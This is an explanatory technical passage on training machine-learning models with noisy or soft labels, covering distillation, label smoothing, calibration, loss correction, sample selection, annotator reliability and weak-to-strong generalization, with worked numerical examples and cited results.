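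In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, the student's training images included no 3s, so it could learn about them only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers corrected its general bias against answering "3". They chose the size of the correction using the test results, which inflates the second figure somewhat.

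They also trained a speech recognition model on 3% of its usual data. Its accuracy was 44.5% with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data. But the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so its probabilities carried information from the other 97%. A teacher trained without reliable labels for hard problems has much less information to pass on. Its probabilities also need to be realistic. According to research reviewed in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate one.

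Label smoothing needs no extra votes and no teacher. The developer picks a number $\alpha$ and turns every hard label $\tilde{y}$ into

$$q_k = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k = \tilde{y}] + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With four options and $\alpha = 0.2$, the labelled answer gets 0.85 and each of the others gets 0.05. This amounts to adding random errors, so it might make matters worse when some labels are already wrong. To test this, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with random ones. The two middle columns below show how the trained model classified the mislabelled training images, and the last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images.

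| $\alpha$ | Repeats the wrong label | Gives the true answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 39.9% | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 48.6% | 0.108 |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 53.0% | 0.156 |

Smoothing reduced memorisation of wrong labels, but the larger amount made calibration worse. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing works by keeping the model's weights small, which reduces the influence of single examples. It may stop helping when many labels are wrong. Wei et al. (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that a negative $\alpha$, which sharpens labels instead of softening them, works better at high error rates.

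Label smoothing has mainly been used in language models to limit overconfidence. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made their calibration significantly worse. Smoothing helped preserve calibration but was much less effective in some settings, which they attribute to the models' internal dimensions and vocabulary size.

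When there is only one labeller, the developer can ask how sure they are. "70% sure of A" doesn't specify how to divide the other 30%, so the developer should also ask which other answers are plausible. Pavlovic and colleagues did not ask for numbers, because research in psychology shows that people are poor at estimating them. Their annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. In one version of the labels, "yes" counted as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and the values were then scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 therefore gave a label of 2/3 for 4 and 1/3 for 9.

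### Checking and rescaling the labels

Labels are calibrated if, for example, answers labelled 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. People and models may be well calibrated on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so the developer should check each band of difficulty separately. The audit used to set the cutoff provides verified answers for a sample from each band. Within a band, the developer groups the labels by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

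If the labels are overconfident, the developer can soften them with a temperature:

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

The best $T$ is the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the verified answers. Here is an invented example with two-option questions:

| Band | Confidence in the label | Labels audited | Correct | Best $T$ | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
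| 4 | 90% | 100 | 70% | 2.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 100 | 58% | 2.6 | 58% |

If the developer had pooled the two bands, the labels with 90% confidence would have been right 80% of the time. Rescaling them all to 80% would have made those in band 2 underconfident and left those in band 4 overconfident. Real data won't fit a single temperature this neatly. An accuracy of 70% measured on 100 labels has a margin of error of about nine points. The developer should fit $T$ on one part of the audited sample and check it on another.

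Rescaling labels with a temperature never changes which answer has the highest probability. If labels with 90% confidence are right only 40% of the time on two-option questions, even the best temperature can only bring them close to 50/50. The labellers are probably making a systematic error, and the developer should correct those labels or leave them out.

### Two kinds of doubt

A 50/50 label is a good training target when a question has no definite answer, but not when the labeller just doesn't know the answer. Whether "Could you send that today?" is polite may have no definite answer, because reasonable people interpret it differently. A labeller who doesn't know whether $2^{67} - 1$ is prime could also choose 50/50, but that question has a definite answer.

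Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the shares of their votes are the correct answer. They compared training on soft labels with training on majority votes, using politeness ratings, ambiguous images and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the human votes on all three datasets, as measured by KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its table implies reductions of 32% for the images, 16% for politeness and 13% for ChaosNLI. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the others.

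The 50/50 label for $2^{67} - 1$ reflects only the labeller's uncertainty. The number is not prime, since it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Suppose the model already gives "not prime" a probability of 99%. The gradient on that answer's logit is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so training lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer. Its loss is 2.31, which would fall to 0.69 if it gave each answer a probability of 50%. After many such examples, the model may learn to express doubt about hard questions in general, including those it can answer.

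Well-calibrated labels have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a labeller is 70% sure of each answer to a set of two-option questions, and is right on 70% of them. The soft labels assign the true answer a probability of 0.7 when the labeller is right and 0.3 when the labeller is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that knows all the answers would therefore learn to report only 58% confidence in them, even though the labels accurately reflect the labeller's uncertainty. Hard labels naming the labeller's best guess would teach it to report 70%.

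Vote shares can also exaggerate the doubt. Suppose ten annotators answer a two-option question independently, each with a 70% chance of being correct. If they split 7–3, the odds in favour of the majority are $(0.7/0.3)^{7-3} \approx 30$ to 1. The majority is therefore about 97% likely to be right, and a soft label of 0.7 is far too low. The 97% figure is wrong if the annotators share a misconception, so the developer should check how often 7–3 majorities are correct in the audited sample.

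The practical solution is to ask labellers whether the problem has one right answer and how sure they are of theirs. If it has no single right answer, the developer can train on the share of labellers who chose each answer. If it does, the developer can train on the best guess but give uncertain labels less weight. For two options and a confidence of $c$, a weight of $2c - 1$ gives a 50/50 label no influence, a 70% label a weight of 0.4 and a certain label full weight. Labels from a weaker model raise the same difficulty, and one method of training a stronger model on them adds a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions.

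The two kinds of question also need different tests. Ordinary calibration measures compare the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. That comparison makes little sense when no single answer is right, so Pavlovic and colleagues compare the whole prediction with the human votes. Confidently answering a question that has no answer is a separate failure and needs its own test.

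### Soft labels in language model fine-tuning

A developer can use soft labels with a language model by presenting the question as multiple choice and training the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with public opinion surveys in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. The prompt describes a group, such as people in the southern United States, and asks a survey question. The soft label is the share of that group who chose each answer. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the Pew Research Center.

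They then tested the models on questions from other rounds of the same survey and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", to match the human answers. Lower is better. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

| Prediction | American Trends Panel | General Social Survey |
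|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model fine-tuned on soft labels | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people from the same group | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Because answers vary from sample to sample, the best any model could do is predict them about as well as a second sample of people would. Fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap between the best prompt and this limit on the first survey, and 50% on the second. The model therefore learned something about how opinions vary that carried over to new questions.

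Opinion questions are ideal for soft labels because the developer wants to predict the distribution of answers. The experiment doesn't show that soft labels help with hard mathematics, where each question has one answer. Soft labels have also been studied less in reinforcement learning. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) notes that methods for handling ambiguous labels had not yet been extended to GRPO.

### Calibration, similarity and confident mistakes

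Soft labels can teach a model how uncertain an answer is, provided that the probabilities are accurate and the model has no more information about the answer than the labeller. They can also teach it which wrong answers are nearly right. In Peterson and colleagues' experiments, models trained on soft labels did about 5% better at predicting people's second choice of label for an image. This could matter in medicine, where confusing two similar infections is usually a smaller mistake than confusing an infection with a broken bone.

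If the labeller is confidently wrong, a soft label is hardly better than a hard one. Suppose the model gives two answers equal probability, and the label puts 95% on the wrong one. The gradient on that answer's logit is −0.45, compared with −0.5 for a wrong hard label.

Pavlovic and colleagues' second dataset shows that a model can easily learn a teacher's pattern even when people disagree with it. Its images are artificial blends of two digits, labelled by an image classifier. Human annotators preferred a different digit on about a third of the images. After training on the classifier's labels, LeNet matched them on 88% of the test images that people disagreed about, compared with 57–59% after training on human labels. The classifier's labels weren't necessarily wrong, since a blended digit may have no right answer, but a model would probably learn a consistent mistake just as easily.

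## Correcting or removing wrong labels during training

When a labeller is confidently wrong, a soft label does almost as much damage as a hard one. Noisy-label learning methods are designed to limit this damage during training. Some adjust the loss or stop training before the model learns the errors, and others remove or replace suspicious labels. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classification and often tested them by changing labels at random, so an error was as likely on a clear photograph as on a blurry one.

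In the doctoral thesis *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (2025), Zhu calls label noise feature-independent if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true answer, and feature-dependent if it also depends on the question. Errors that concentrate in hard examples are feature-dependent because difficulty is a property of the question. An example is a set of labels that are wrong on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones.

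### Loss correction

Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and labellers choose the wrong one 20% of the time. A transition matrix records this, with a row for each true answer and a column for each label:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to use the matrix. In forward correction, the developer converts the model's probabilities for the true answers, $p_j$, into probabilities for the labels before computing the loss:

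$$\Pr(\tilde{y} = i \mid x) = \sum_j T_{ji}\, p_j.$$

A model that is certain of A then predicts the label A with 80% probability and B with 20%. An occasional B label fits this prediction, so the model can stay certain of A. After training, the developer leaves out the matrix and uses $p$ directly.

Backward correction changes the loss instead. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the formula for two answers. If $\rho_A$ is the probability that a true A gets the label B, and $\rho_B$ the reverse, the corrected loss for a label A is

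$$\tilde{\ell}(A) = \frac{(1-\rho_B)\,\ell(A) - \rho_A\,\ell(B)}{1 - \rho_A - \rho_B}.$$

If a model gives A a probability of 90%, then $\ell(A) = 0.105$ and $\ell(B) = 2.303$. With both error rates at 20%, the corrected loss is −0.627 for a label A and 3.035 for a label B. If the true answer is A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the loss on the true label. The correction therefore removes the effect of the errors on average, but individual losses vary more. This variation grows as errors become more common, because the denominator falls from 0.6 when both rates are 20% to 0.1 when both are 45%. The developer then needs far more data.

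Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images after swapping labels between similar categories, such as trucks and cars. Forward correction usually worked better. Here are its results when 60% of the labels in the affected categories were wrong:

| Dataset | Clean labels | Wrong labels, no correction | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
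| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

These are single runs, but the differences are large. The model did nearly as well with the true matrix as with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, the estimated matrix did not help.

To estimate the matrix, Patrini and colleagues first trained a network on the noisy labels. For each category, they found an image that the network was very confident about, and used the network's predicted label probabilities for that image as the category's row. This method requires at least one image per category whose true answer is certain. If errors concentrate in hard examples, it will probably underestimate the error rate, because the examples that a network is most confident about tend to be easy. In the 5% and 35% case, the estimated error rate would be close to 5%.

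Errors that arose naturally were also harder to correct. On a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a clean label. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.8%. Further training on the 50,000 clean labels raised it to 80.4%, while training on the clean labels alone gave 75.2%.

### One correction for easy and hard questions

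Return to the two-answer questions, and suppose half are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 35% wrong. The average is 20%, so a developer who knows only the average would use the matrix above. Consider a group of similar hard questions whose true answer is A. Of their labels, 65% are A, and forward correction gives the lowest loss when

$$0.2 + 0.6\,p = 0.65, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.75.$$

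The model should be certain of A but learns to give it a probability of only 75%. The table shows the same calculation for easy questions and for a group of very hard ones on which most labels are wrong.

| Questions | Correct labels | No correction | Corrected for 20% errors | Corrected for the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 65% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |
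| Very hard | 40% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 |

On the very hard questions, the model already gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%, and the correction raises this to 67%. If the error rate $e$ is the same in both directions and below 50%, and a share $q$ of the labels are A, the corrected probability of A is $(q - e)/(1 - 2e)$, or the nearest value between 0 and 1. This is above one half exactly when $q$ is. With enough data, the correction can therefore change how confident the model is, but not which of the two answers it gives.

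Correcting for label errors can change a model's answer when correct and flawed examples have different error rates. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 30% of flawed ones. A proof that is equally likely to be correct or flawed has a 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5% chance of acceptance. A model trained on the grader's verdicts should therefore call a proof correct only if it predicts a chance of acceptance above 62.5%. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of label differently during training has the same effect.

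A developer who has audited each band of difficulty can remedy this by using a separate matrix for each band, as the last column of the table suggests. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes attempts to go further and estimate a matrix for each example. Using one matrix for a whole band still means assuming that errors are spread evenly within it. If the 35% of labels that are wrong all come from one special case that every labeller overlooks, the labels on those questions are always wrong, and a model trained with the band's matrix learns to give the wrong answer with certainty.

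### Robust losses

With ordinary cross-entropy, the examples that disagree most with the model have the most influence on training. Robust losses reduce that influence, and the developer doesn't need to know the error rates. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled answer and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The pull on the labelled answer's logit is $p^q(1 - p)$, compared with $1 - p$ for cross-entropy:

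| Probability of the labelled answer | Cross-entropy | $q = 0.7$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At $q = 0.7$, a label that the model gives a probability of 2% has about one-sixteenth of its usual influence. This helps when the label is wrong, but correct labels on hard questions that the model gets badly wrong lose just as much influence, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

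Other robust losses can make hard tasks difficult to learn even when all the labels are right. Patrini and colleagues compared several of them with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, cross-entropy reached 68.5% accuracy, the "unhinged" loss reached 50.9%, and the Savage loss reached 1.4%, about the same as guessing among 100 categories. On CIFAR-10, both robust losses came within a few points of cross-entropy.

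### Early learning and memorisation

A neural network trained on partly wrong labels often learns the right answers first and memorises the errors later. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, show this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it predicted the wrong labels it had been trained on.

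This happens because the gradient, as with soft labels, depends on the difference between the prediction and the label, here $p - \tilde{y}$. At the start, every example has a similar influence, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so training moves the model in roughly the right direction. Once the model predicts the correct labels well, $p - \tilde{y}$ is close to zero for them, so the wrong labels have the largest gradients and the model begins to fit them one by one. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points.

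The simplest way to use this is early stopping, where the developer stops training when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops improving. This can work even if the validation labels contain errors, as long as the errors are random. Memorising the errors in the training set doesn't help the model predict the different errors in the validation set, so validation accuracy still falls at about the right time to stop.

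Zhu tested this on BERT, a small language model from 2018. On news articles in four topics, replacing 70% of the labels at random reduced BERT's accuracy by only about 10%. The results were worse on headlines in Hausa, a West African language, where a program had assigned the labels using lists of keywords. For instance, it gave the label "Africa" to a headline that mentioned an African country. About 50% of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. BERT could learn the keyword rule, which raised its score on a validation set labelled by the same program, so early stopping did not detect the problem.

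Co-teaching, label smoothing and two kinds of transition matrix hardly helped. The best of them improved on plain early stopping by less than 4 points with random errors and less than 1.5 points with keyword errors. One matrix contained the true error rates but still couldn't correct the keyword errors, because they depended on the words in each headline as well as on the true topic.

Pretraining affects which labels a model learns first. In Zhu's experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, a version pretrained on only a million words tended to fit the wrong labels sooner than the right ones. Early in training, the fully pretrained version did better on clean labels than on noisy ones, even though it had trained only on the noisy ones. Knowledge from pretraining probably makes early learning more reliable, but may not help on hard questions the model knows little about.

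Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularisation, allows training to continue without memorising the errors. For each example, the developer keeps a target $t$, such as a running average of the model's past predictions, and adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\langle p_i, t_i\rangle$ measures how well the current prediction matches the target. The extra term decreases as the match improves. This table applies their gradient formula to two-answer questions whose true answer is A, with $\lambda = 2$ and the current prediction equal to the target. A positive gradient lowers the logit of A, and a negative one raises it.

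| Question | Model's probability of A | Label | Gradient from the label | Gradient from the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, mislabelled | 0.9 | B | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hard, correctly labelled | 0.1 | A | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Hard, mislabelled | 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the target cancels most of the wrong label's influence, as intended. In the second, the model was wrong early in training, so the target cancels most of a correct label's influence. In the third, the model was undecided, so the wrong label has its full effect. The method works well on questions that the model gets right early in training, which are mostly the easy ones.

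### Selecting and relabelling examples

Because networks tend to fit correct labels first, mislabelled examples usually have a higher loss early in training. Several methods use this to decide which examples to keep.

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks at once:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in a small batch.
2. It selects the examples with the lowest losses. The developer sets how many, using an estimate of the error rate.
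3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

The exchange makes it less likely that a network will reinforce its own mistakes, although the two often become more alike as training continues.

DivideMix (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) also uses two networks, but it keeps the examples with suspect labels. It divides the examples into a low-loss group and a high-loss group by fitting a mixture of two bell curves to their losses. It replaces the labels in the high-loss group with the networks' own predictions.

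Northcutt and colleagues' confident learning method uses predicted probabilities to find labels that may be wrong. The developer splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is trained on the labels it checks. For each label, the developer averages the probability that the models gave it on examples with that label. An example labelled A is suspicious if the model's probability for another label, B, is at least as high as the average for B.

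To see how low-loss selection affects hard examples, suppose a developer has 800 easy examples, 40 of them mislabelled, and 200 hard ones, 60 of them mislabelled. The developer knows that 10% of the labels are wrong and drops the 100 examples with the highest loss. Assume that the 40 easy errors are dropped first and that the model performs at chance on the hard questions, so the other 60 are drawn at random from the hard set.

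| | Before | After dropping 100 | After relabelling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 800 | 760 | 800 |
| Wrong easy labels | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard examples | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Wrong hard labels | 60 | 42 | 84 |
| Error rate, hard | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Error rate, all | 10% | 4.7% | 8.4% |

Of the 60 hard examples dropped, 42 had correct labels. The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the error rate among hard examples doesn't change, and the developer has discarded 30% of them. If an example's loss were somewhat informative, so that each mislabelled hard example was twice as likely to be dropped as a correctly labelled one, the hard error rate would fall to 23%, but the developer would still discard about 32 correctly labelled hard examples.

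The last column shows the result if the developer replaces the 100 labels with the model's answers. This assumes that every question has two possible answers and that a high loss means the model prefers the one that differs from the label. Relabelling corrects 18 of the 60 hard labels and makes the other 42 wrong, so the hard error rate rises to 42%, even though the overall figure looks better. Relabelling helps only where the model is more likely to be right than the existing label.

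Confident learning makes the opposite mistake and keeps more of the hard examples, along with more of their errors. Suppose the average probability for B is 85%, mostly because of easy examples. If the model gives B only 65% on a hard question wrongly labelled A, the method does not flag the label.

Liu and colleagues note that keeping low-loss examples also slows learning, because the model already predicts these examples well, so their gradients are small. They add that the examples may be too similar to one another for the model to generalise well.

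Zhu used the AUC to measure how well the loss separates wrong labels from right ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Errors | AUC without special methods | AUC with co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 70%, random | 0.957 | 0.901 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, from keywords | 0.766 | 0.678 |
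| Hausa headlines | 50%, from keywords | 0.652 | 0.622 |

The loss identified random errors very well but keyword errors poorly, although there were fewer keyword errors. Keyword errors differ from errors on hard questions, so the exact figures may not apply to hard questions. But the figures do show how much worse selection can get when errors depend on the question.

### Separating hard examples from mislabelled ones

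Most ways of telling hard examples from mislabelled ones use more information than a single loss value.

Some methods follow the model's predictions over time, as dataset cartography does. Zhu describes several that keep a running average of predictions and remove an example when its label conflicts with the average. Averaging reduces the effect of temporary fluctuations, but if the model never learns to answer a hard question, its average prediction will conflict with the label even when the label is correct.

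Selecting within groups prevents easy examples from displacing hard ones. A method called Unicon selects the same number of examples from every category because low-loss selection otherwise favours some categories. A developer could similarly select within bands of difficulty, dropping 5% of the easy examples and 30% of the hard ones in the case above. This guarantees that most of the hard examples are kept, but it doesn't help identify which of them have wrong labels.

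A reference model can supply information that the first model lacks. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, score each token, or piece of a word, in the training data by how much its loss falls between a base model $\theta$ and a better model $\theta'$:

$$\text{score} = \ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta').$$

They then fine-tune only on the tokens with the highest scores. Mindermann and colleagues had used a similar comparison in 2022 to choose whole examples. Suppose the base model gives two labels a probability of 10% each, for a loss of 2.3. After training on a few hundred audited hard problems, it gives the first label 40% and the second 5%, for losses of 0.9 and 3.0. The first example scores 1.4 and is probably hard but correctly labelled. The second scores −0.7 and is probably mislabelled. The comparison works only if the reference model is better than the base model at hard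 questions, which it may not be if it was trained only on easy examples.

Pang and colleagues used this score mainly to remove uninformative tokens, such as stock phrases, and report consistent improvements. They count a token as mislabelled if training on it doesn't help, so their results don't show that the score can find false steps in a solution. Their analysis does explain why more data can't make up for poor data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error after training on all $M$ tokens is at most

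$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of tokens with wrong labels. With a million tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is only 0.003. Collecting more tokens of the same quality would hardly lower the bound.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If the developer knows who supplied each label, the identity of the annotator is another source of information. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while fine-tuning a language model. For a question with $K$ options, they treat each label as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess. If the model gives option $k$ a probability of $p_k$, annotator $i$ chooses that option with probability

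$$\beta_i\, p_k + (1 - \beta_i) \cdot \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

Training adjusts $\beta_i$, the expertise of annotator $i$, together with the model's parameters. If an annotator often contradicts what the model is learning from the others, $\beta_i$ falls and that annotator's labels have less influence. The method needs no clean labels, and it works even if every question has only one label, which makes majority voting impossible.

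On three text datasets with real annotators, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. In one task, deciding whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, REALM reached 92.4% with one label per comment, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7%. Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately combined the most and least reliable annotators, so REALM might help less with a typical group. On a fourth dataset, whose annotators were about equally reliable, REALM made almost no difference.

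They also simulated three annotators, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10%. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions for their largest model, which has 780 million parameters. With true labels, the model scored 70.7%.

| Wrong answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mostly the next option in the list | 45.0% | 64.5% |
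| Always a fixed number of options away | 60.7% | 65.5% |

The gain in the last row may be smaller simply because of how Ghiasvand and colleagues generated the systematic errors. They produced each annotator's wrong answers by moving a fixed number of places along the list from the true answer, returning to the start after the last option. With only two or three options, one of the two unreliable annotators therefore always gives the true answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues instead interpret the smaller gain as a sign that systematic errors partly hide an annotator's unreliability. But on the three datasets with four or five options, REALM's average gain was nearly as large for fixed offsets (6.9 points) as for random errors (7.4 points).

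However, these errors differed from one annotator to another. If all the annotators overlook the same special case, their labels agree and give REALM no evidence that any of them are wrong.

Errors on hard questions cause a further problem, because REALM gives each annotator a single expertise value for all questions. Suppose one annotator labels all the two-answer questions from the earlier example, with 5% errors on easy ones and 35% on hard ones. If $\beta = 0.6$, REALM's formula becomes $0.6\,p + 0.2$, which is the forward correction for 20% errors. A model trained with it gives the right answer to a hard question a probability of 0.75, as before. REALM might also undervalue specialists who label only the hardest questions, because the model is often wrong on those questions and will make their correct labels look unreliable.

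Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting an annotator's expertise vary with the question but leave this to future work. Their multi-task version gives each annotator a separate expertise value for each task. A developer could try treating bands of difficulty as separate tasks, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### A small set of clean labels

Zhu's thesis suggests that a few clean labels help more than a sophisticated method. Zhu compared five ways of training RoBERTa on labels from automatic rules, across eight English datasets. All five produced models more accurate than the rules when Zhu used a clean validation set to choose the settings and stopping point, but none clearly beat the rules when the validation labels came from those same rules.

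A developer who has clean examples can train on them. On most of the classification tasks, fine-tuning on as few as 10 clean examples per category beat one of the best noisy-label methods, which used the same examples only for validation. Training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones, as Mallen and Belrose did, worked about as well as any other approach. With 50 clean examples per category, the noisy data improved accuracy by less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

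Performance was generally best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the noisy ones, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. The model learns where the rules are wrong from examples whose clean labels contradict the noisy ones. When a developer audits hard problems, the mislabelled ones are therefore especially valuable for training. Testing needs a separate random sample, because accuracy measured on examples chosen for their errors would be distorted.

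Zhu found that fine-tuning a large language model on 32 high-quality translations worked better than fine-tuning it on 1,024 medium-quality ones. The model could already translate, so the examples mainly had to elicit that ability. Clean labels may help less with hard problems that require something the model hasn't learned.

### What each technique assumes

Transition matrices and REALM require a fixed list of answers, so they can apply to a verdict on a proof but not to the proof itself. Early stopping and selection also work on long solutions. Each technique depends on an assumption that errors in hard examples may violate:

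| Technique | What it assumes | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Transition matrix | The error rates are known and apply evenly to all questions that share the matrix | Answers to questions that labellers consistently get wrong |
| Robust loss | The model gives correct labels a reasonable probability | Lessons from correct labels that the model finds very unlikely |
| Early stopping and early-learning regularisation | The model learns the right answers before the errors | Answers that the model gets wrong, or is unsure of, early in training |
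| Co-teaching | Wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones | Hard examples that it discards |
| DivideMix | The model is more often right than the labels it replaces | Correct hard labels that it overwrites |
| Confident learning | Models trained on the rest of the data can recognise an error with confidence | Errors on questions where those models are unsure or repeat the mistake |
| REALM | Annotators differ in reliability, and each is equally reliable on every question | Answers that all the annotators get wrong |

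## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Noisy-label methods can't recover an answer that every labeller gets wrong, unless the model being trained can already work it out. A capable model sometimes can, because it was trained on far more text than any one labeller has read, and flawed labels might be enough to show it what the task is. Testing this requires problems that are hard for the labeller but have known answers, so researchers use a small model in place of the human labeller and train a larger model on its labels.

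### The procedure and its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this procedure:

1. Split a dataset with known answers in half, and train the weak model (the teacher) on the true labels of one half.
2. Have the teacher label the other half.
3. Fine-tune the strong model (the student) on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the strong model on true labels, and test all three models on new questions.

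The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{Student} - \text{Teacher}}{\text{Ceiling} - \text{Teacher}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on the test questions, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true labels. In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear probes on two newer vision models that had learned from unlabelled images.

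| Student | Teacher | Student after weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points. It is more accurate than the ResNet-50 student, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is higher.

PGR also doesn't show whether the weak labels helped, because it ignores what the student could do before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on multiple-choice answers from a 1-billion-parameter one. The teacher scored 43.1%, the student 74.7% and the ceiling 81.2%, for a PGR of 0.83. But the student had scored 73.8% before this training, which is already a PGR of 0.81. Training on weak labels added 0.9 points, or 12% of the 7.4 points added by training on true labels. This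 percentage, like the SGR, is measured from the student's zero-shot score, and it is more useful than PGR to a developer deciding whether to train on weak labels.

### Results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
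|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about science, ethics, sentiment and other topics | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

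Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels (students) nearly always outperform the model that produced the labels (the teacher). On chess puzzles, however, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model did zero-shot. Chess results improved when the training was split into several smaller steps, with a small model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. Splitting the training this way helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling.

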